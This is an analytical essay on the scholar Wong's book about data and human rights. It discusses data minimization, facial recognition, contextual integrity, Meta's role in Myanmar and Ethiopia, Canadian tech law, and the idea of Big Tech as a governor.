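The hosts of The Creative Process also asked about the benefits of collecting environmental data. Wong said that more data would improve models of how climate change will affect life on Earth, and that she probably would not apply minimization to climate science. Her example was a lake in Ontario where researchers had taken samples to study the start of the Anthropocene, the proposed geological age of human influence. This exemption is consistent with her theory, because data about lake mud do not affect anyone's autonomy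 or dignity. Household electricity readings would have been a harder case, because they are useful for cutting emissions but also show when people are at home. A sensible rule would apply minimization to data about people, whatever the field of research.

In the same answer she said it was important to live now and not in a "projected future", whether of "killer robots" or of the worst climate forecasts. She wanted solutions for today, such as reaching net zero emissions by 2050. But governments adopted that target because of projections about the rest of the century. They were acting now against a projected harm, and people who worry about losing control of AI want the same approach.

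Wong told UBC Okanagan that she doesn't want to stop AI's development, and that conceding control to machines is "a choice, not a conclusion". Cars are faster and stronger than people, she said, yet nobody imagined them taking over. The comparison is reassuring only if AI stays as passive as a car, and people who fear superintelligence expect that it won't. We also control cars with brakes, licences and speed limits, which act on the machine and its driver, while data minimization acts on data, one of the ingredients of AI.

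Wong's later work has similar concerns. At the University of Toronto panel, she warned that a small, powerful group increasingly drives AI development and that its interests may differ from the public's. Her website lists a reply to the AI researcher Samuel Bowman in the journal *Critical AI* in June 2025. Bowman had argued in a 2023 survey that developers had no reliable way to steer large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The title of Wong's reply, *Don't Forget That There Are People in the Data*, has the same emphasis as her answer about superintelligence.

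Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026) reported that, in September 2026, warnings from inside the industry revived the debate over whether AI could escape human control. The former Anthropic employee whose warning UBC News had picked up said the threat could come by the end of the decade, some twenty years before the net-zero deadline Wong had offered as a solution for today. In October 2026, according to CDSN, Wong discussed on *Battle Rhythm* how to get large technology companies to behave more responsibly, through international incentives as well as punishment.

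## Why human rights rather than privacy, and who must uphold them

Wong takes her four values from René Cassin, a French jurist who helped draft the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Cassin compared the Declaration to the portico of a temple, and Wong reprints a drawing of this portico in her first chapter. Dignity, liberty, equality and brotherhood are the foundation. Four columns of particular rights, from the right to life to the right to education, stand on it and support a pediment of duties and limits. Wong wants to start from the foundation rather than from privacy, which is in Article 12 and is only part of one column.

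### The four values

She renames two of them, changing liberty to autonomy, to stress human agency, and brotherhood to community. In the book, autonomy means making choices and acting on them freely. Dignity is a person's worth, equality means being treated without discrimination and to a certain baseline standard, and community concerns sociality and membership. She warns that none of these words has a simple definition.

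Article 1 of the Declaration supports her list, since it says that all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights" and should treat one another "in a spirit of brotherhood". But by renaming brotherhood "community", Wong replaces an instruction about how to behave with membership, which is something a person has. The instruction would be more help to a householder deciding how much of the street his doorbell should film. Wong could have kept it and still used the word "community", since Article 29 gives everyone duties to the community.

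Community is also easy to forget. In her reaction for the University of Toronto to the Toronto launch, the student Imogen Bechan-Revis listed the four pillars as dignity, liberty, equality and autonomy. Her list leaves out community and counts one value twice, as liberty and autonomy.

Wong wanted tools that would last longer than a right-by-right analysis. There are "dozens and dozens" of human rights, she told the Schwartz Reisman Institute, and the way data affect each one may change as AI advances. For example, a 2010 list of the ways data threaten rights would probably have omitted chatbots that imitate the dead, but anyone could still have asked whether such a chatbot respected a person's dignity.

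Values are vaguer than rights such as privacy. Judges have a standard way to decide whether a government's interference with a right was lawful, necessary and proportionate, but they have none for values. In the book's invented family, Jason Madeup can appeal to the value of community because neighbours share footage to catch parcel thieves, and his wife Claire can appeal to it on behalf of everyone who walks down the street. Appealing to community helps them see what they disagree about, but somebody still has to settle the disagreement.

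### "So what?"

Wong's case against leading with privacy is partly about persuasion. She told the institute that a conversation that stops at privacy will meet a "So what?" response. Many people believe they have nothing to fear because they have done nothing wrong, or will happily give up some privacy to see advertisements for things they like. Jason says much the same when Claire wants to disable their doorbell. Claire replies that most of the people in the footage did not choose the camera, and that some can't reach public transit without passing it. Her reply is effective because it shifts the argument from Jason's secrets to other people's choices. Wong shifts the argument in the same way when she says the issue is how people ought to be treated, "not as means for profit".

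Wong may be right about what persuades people, though she gave no evidence for it. A man who likes targeted advertisements could dismiss concerns about autonomy too, by saying he chose them. Defenders of privacy also have an answer to people who say they have "nothing to hide". The American law professor Daniel Solove argued in 2007 that this wrongly treats privacy as hiding bad things. He compared the real harm to Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials hold a file that the accused man cannot see or correct. Rafaela Aldaco and Samantha Johnson were in roughly that position when background reports led one of them to lose a home and the other to nearly lose one.

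Wong made a better argument to The Creative Process. Once collecting data has violated someone's autonomy and dignity, she said, "you can't just go back and fix that by making it private." An insurer could encrypt a customer's step counts and still use them to raise her premium. This is a good reason not to confuse privacy with security, but a weaker reason to give up on privacy law, which in Canada and Europe also limits what companies may collect.

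### A face in public

Wong's most detailed example in her interview with David Carty on Applause's podcast was facial recognition. She finds it odd to call a face private, because people use their faces whenever they deal with one another. But she thinks the technology can still violate autonomy and dignity and lead to discrimination.

The software finds a face in an image and converts it into a set of numbers called a template. It compares the template with others in a database and reports any that are similar enough to pass a threshold, which somebody has to choose. A stranger on a bus sees the same face but can't look up the person's name.

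The harm to equality comes from higher error rates for some groups. Suppose 100,000 people a day pass through a station where cameras scan faces for wanted suspects. The system raises a false alarm once in 10,000 faces for most passengers, but once in 1,000 for one group that makes up a tenth of the crowd. That group gets ten false alarms a day, while the other 90,000 passengers get nine in total. A gap this large is realistic, since in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and Black faces as for white ones.

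A false match can also be humiliating. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020, after software matched his old driving licence photograph to a blurry picture of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. Wong asked Carty's listeners not to think only of such extreme cases. Facial recognition can harm autonomy even when it identifies the right person. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and police appear to have used facial recognition to identify and find him. More accurate software would have spared Williams, but it would make people like Glukhin easier to find.

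However, Glukhin won his case partly on privacy. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated his right to respect for private life, as well as his freedom of expression. In 2021, Canadian regulators similarly found that Clearview AI, which had gathered billions of pictures of faces from websites, had broken privacy law. They did not accept that the company could take the pictures because anyone could see them. Wong told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that Kashmir Hill's reporting on Clearview had been really useful to her.

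Wong criticizes a narrow idea of privacy. She told Carty that North Americans think of privacy as a barrier between "me and everybody else". The New York-based philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has defined it differently since 2004. Under her theory of *contextual integrity*, people have privacy when information about them flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. Judging a flow means asking whom the information is about, what kind it is, who sends and receives it, and on what terms.

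Normally, other passengers see a passenger's face and soon forget it. With facial recognition, the police get an image of her face with a name attached, and they can keep it. The recipient and the terms have changed, so the passenger has lost privacy even though her face was always visible. Nissenbaum can therefore explain the harm Wong describes without calling faces secret.

One difficulty for Nissenbaum is that norms change. In December 2025 Amazon began to offer a feature called Familiar Faces on Ring doorbells in the United States, which tells householders when someone they know is at the door and who it is. If every doorbell did this, callers might come to expect it. Nissenbaum responds by judging new flows of information by moral and political values, including autonomy and equality, as well as by custom. Wong's values would be useful in making that judgment, and they work better for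 that purpose than as a replacement for privacy.

### Digital trespassing

Wong's interviewers often asked about boundaries. Carty asked whether a new expectation of data privacy would be enough to move technology companies, and The Creative Process put the question "Does privacy exist anymore?" at the top of its interview. In *Digital Trespassing*, an episode of her literature podcast, Linda Morra (2025) asked when datafication becomes trespass and when people get to say that it has gone too far. Morra, who studies the archives of women writers, also asked how a library's way of preserving things differs from a company's.

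Privacy is better pictured as protection from trespassing than as secrecy, because someone who climbs into a front garden is trespassing even if the whole street can see the flowers. Wong's view differs from this picture in two ways. She denies that people simply own data about themselves, as they might own a garden. She also doesn't trust individual consent to settle whether others may use that data, so clicking "accept" is not enough in the way a garden owner's invitation would be.

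A famous voice raises the same puzzle as a face. CBC's *BC Today* interviewed Wong about AI, ethics and Scarlett Johansson's voice in May 2024, two days after Johansson complained that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded eerily like hers. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress, and withdrew it. Millions of people already knew how Johansson sounds, so the problem, whatever it was, was not that someone had revealed a secret.

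### Who owes the duties

Human rights treaties bind states. In her summary for the Next Big Idea Club, Wong writes that businesses "must respect human rights", and asks, "But what if they don't?" Legally, "must" is too strong. The relevant standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Their main author was John Ruggie, a political scientist whom Wong cites in the book. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, while companies *should* respect rights by not infringing them and by dealing with any harm they are involved in. Victims should be able to get a remedy. But the principles are not a treaty, and nobody can take a company to court simply for ignoring them. The EU turned part of them into law for large companies in 2024, then agreed in December 2025 to confine that law to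 the very largest and delay it until 2029.

Wong thinks this division of labour is out of date because large technology companies now govern. She defines governing as creating order around shared expectations, with rules and ways to enforce them. Wong (2024) gives some small examples in *Big Tech*. Twitter decided that a message could have 140 characters, then 280, then more for people who paid. Apple took a 30% commission from software developers, who had to accept it to reach iPhone owners.

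Meta is her main example. She told The Creative Process that it reaches between three and four billion people every day. The company's figure for September 2023 was 3.14 billion, near the bottom of her range and more than twice the population of any country. Meta's community standards determine what these users may post. Since 2020 its Oversight Board, which the law professor Noah Feldman proposed, has made binding decisions on individual posts and cited human rights law, although no human rights treaty binds Meta. The board upheld the ban Facebook imposed on Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol but told the company to set a time limit, and Facebook chose two years.

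Wong says Meta's Oversight Board has proved some of its critics wrong. But it had decided only 34 cases by February 2023. It rules on content and cannot tell Meta to collect less data, the change Wong most wants.

Reaching people is also different from governing them. Meta can't tax or imprison anyone, and its users can leave. But when Canada's Parliament passed a law in 2023 to make platforms pay for news, Meta responded by changing what a whole country could read on its platforms. Wong's summary mentions that Google and Facebook were threatening to block news. Google settled that November for C$100 million a year. Meta began blocking news in August, the month when wildfires forced people from their homes in Kelowna, where Wong works, and residents couldn't share news reports about the fires on Facebook. Wong calls this denying millions of people access to news, which is an exaggeration,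 because anyone could still visit a newspaper's website.

### Myanmar and Ethiopia

Wong's most serious charge is that Meta's platforms have been shown to have "fueled genocide in multiple places". In her interview with The Creative Process, she named Ethiopia and Myanmar, but the evidence for the two cases is quite different.

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission concluded the next year that prosecutors should investigate the country's top generals for genocide. It called Facebook "a useful instrument" for people spreading hate, in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet, and judged the company's response slow and ineffective. Facebook admitted in November 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. "Fueled" is a fair word for Facebook's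 role, but nobody knows how much of the violence the posts caused. The mission did not establish this and asked for an independent study.

Wong claimed too much about Ethiopia. A UN commission of experts reported war crimes and crimes against humanity in the war that began in Tigray in 2020, but its mandate ended in October 2023 without a finding of genocide. The evidence about Facebook's part in the violence is serious. The whistleblower Frances Haugen told the US Senate in 2021 that the platform was fanning ethnic conflict there, and the Oversight Board asked Meta that December for an independent assessment. Abrham Meareg is suing Meta in Kenya over posts that he says led to the murder of his father, a chemistry professor, and a Kenyan court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case. This evidence supports a claim about incitement to ethnic violence, but not one about genocide.

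Myanmar poses another problem for Wong's argument. The state that owed the Rohingya their human rights had an army that was spreading propaganda through fake Facebook pages. In August 2018 Facebook removed the army's commander-in-chief from the platform. This was an especially clear case of a company governing, but Myanmar's government would have been an especially bad choice to put in charge of Facebook.

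Wong moved straight from genocide to the excessive collection of data, but the two are only loosely linked. Data about users' behaviour help Facebook decide which posts to promote. Collecting less might have slowed the spread of hatred somewhat, but Facebook also needed many more moderators who could read Burmese.

### Two decades without guardrails

Mia Funk and Aaron Goldberg asked Wong whether it had been wrong to leave technology "without guardrails for almost 20 years". She declined to say so, replying that this would be a moral judgement "we probably couldn't have had even 10 years ago". She added that the makers of AI pay too little attention to the people in their data.

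She was too generous. Ten years earlier, in 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how much data US intelligence agencies were getting from technology companies. Europe had had a data protection law since 1995, and Ruggie's principles were two years old. The hosts' premise is also doubtful. In PolCommTech's *Regulating Big Tech with Taylor Owen*, Owen, a Canadian scholar of technology policy, says it is wrong to think of the industry as unregulated in any meaningful way, and that the real debate is about how governments regulate it and whether they do enough.

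Wong thinks new rules should focus on data. She complained to the Schwartz Reisman Institute that US officials were asking AI companies to define AI, and that people discussed algorithms as if they had nothing to do with the data behind them. She expects rules about data to restrain algorithms too, so she is more interested in limiting data collection and use than in explaining what happens inside each "black box".

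A US case soon gave her some support. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned the company from using the technology for security for five years and made it delete the photographs and any algorithms developed from them. But the same data can be used in very different algorithms. Facebook could use the same records to show people either their friends' latest posts or whatever would keep them scrolling longest, and a rule about data collection would not determine which.

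### What happened to the Canadian law

In October 2023 Wong told Carty that Canada was following the EU, with legislation on its way through Parliament. The main bill, C-27, would have replaced the country's private-sector privacy law and created its first federal law on AI. That bill and a later one on online harms both died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued. Tech Policy Press' *Canada's Post-Election Outlook on Tech Policy* lists AI and online harms among the questions Mark Carney's government still had to work out after the 2025 election.

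According to the Burlington Gazette's *Is there going to be a Reckoning for the Social Media platforms?*, Carney's Liberals had promised to hold platforms accountable for the content they host, and the government was reportedly considering a social media ban. Both ideas address what people see online but do little about data collection.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has restricted facial recognition, Wong's main example. It bans companies from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, and it allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only in limited circumstances.

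Companies also try to shape such laws before they pass. *Exploring the Influence of Big Tech Lobbying on Canadian Tech Policy* (2026) describes efforts around the world to weaken rules, delay them and block oversight, often by methods that seem designed to hide the extent of the influence. The companies that Wong says govern therefore also influence the laws meant to regulate them.

### Governing the governors

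By 2025 Wong was lecturing more on tech companies than on data. She gave a talk called "What Kind of Governor is Big Tech?" at several universities. McMaster University's *Research in Progress Seminar* (2025) listed it for September and gave her book *Mirrored States: How to Govern Big Tech* as under contract with Penguin Canada.

The talk depends on a distinction between power and authority. Someone has authority when people defer to them because they think they should, and power when they can get people to do what they otherwise would not. Political scientists usually think that bodies other than states govern by authority alone. A human rights organisation, for example, can't force a government to free a prisoner, but ministers may listen because they respect it. Wong argues that large technology companies are different because they are so embedded in daily life that people comply whether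 or not they think the companies have any right to make the rules. Her earlier 2024 article used both words for what these companies have.

In the abstract for her November lecture at UBC (2025), Wong also argued that "monopoly" is too narrow a term for technology companies' influence. The day before the lecture, a US federal judge ruled that Meta did not hold a monopoly in social networking. The ruling did not change the rules Meta sets for more than three billion people. Even if the judge had broken up the company, Instagram's new owner could have kept collecting the same data.

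At Carleton University, Wong said that these companies govern through access rules and algorithms, and she challenged policymakers and citizens to "govern the governors" in ways that go beyond corporate regulation. In a column in *The Globe and Mail* on 23 January 2026, she called for holding Big Tech accountable for governing people's lives. That March, Mél Hogan linked to the column from an episode of her podcast *The Data Fix*, which also covered Big Tech's encroachment on governance.

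This shift partly addresses the most direct scholarly criticism of the book. In *Kolonisasi Kewargaan Digital*, a review in an Indonesian journal of government, Al Akbar (2026) praises Wong for putting people back at the centre of the debate but says she tends to assume that the language of human rights is adequate. He argues that individual rights often fail to capture the collective and structural side of digital power. He worries most about citizenship, because people may lose the ability to argue and decide things together as states and companies turn them into profiles and scores, even if each person keeps some privacy.

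Doubts of this kind predate Wong's book. In *New Technologies and the Return to Human Rights*, a review of another book on data and human rights, Anna Su recalls that academic criticism of human rights peaked in the decade before the pandemic, and that some critics thought the whole idea flawed. Su also discussed *We, the Data* with Wong at its Toronto launch.

Al Akbar is a little hard on Wong, who makes community one of her four values and insists that data are collective. Human rights are also less individual than he suggests, since they include voting, assembly and belonging to a trade union. But he has found a real gap in how they protect people from collective harm. Robert Williams can sue over a wrongful arrest that facial recognition led to, but it is much less clear who could bring a case, or against whom, if the technology makes a whole neighbourhood reluctant to attend protests.

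Al Akbar also objects that stickiness describes how data cling to people without explaining why this matters so much morally. He would explain it using the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that people experience the world through their bodies, so a record of someone's sleep or movements is a trace of that person's life and not just information about it. Wong already gives part of the explanation by appealing to dignity, but she asserts the connection between data and dignity more often than she argues for it.

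Wong returned to accountability in October 2026, when, according to CDSN, she and Steve Saideman discussed different tools for regulating social media companies on *Battle Rhythm*. There is a good case for the mix of incentives and punishment she discussed in the episode. The European Commission's €200 million fine on Meta equalled about half a day of the company's revenue and came more than a year after the offence began. An incentive could work earlier, for instance if governments bought software only from companies that let outsiders inspect how they use data. But that would have little effect on a company that earns far more from advertising than it could from government contracts.
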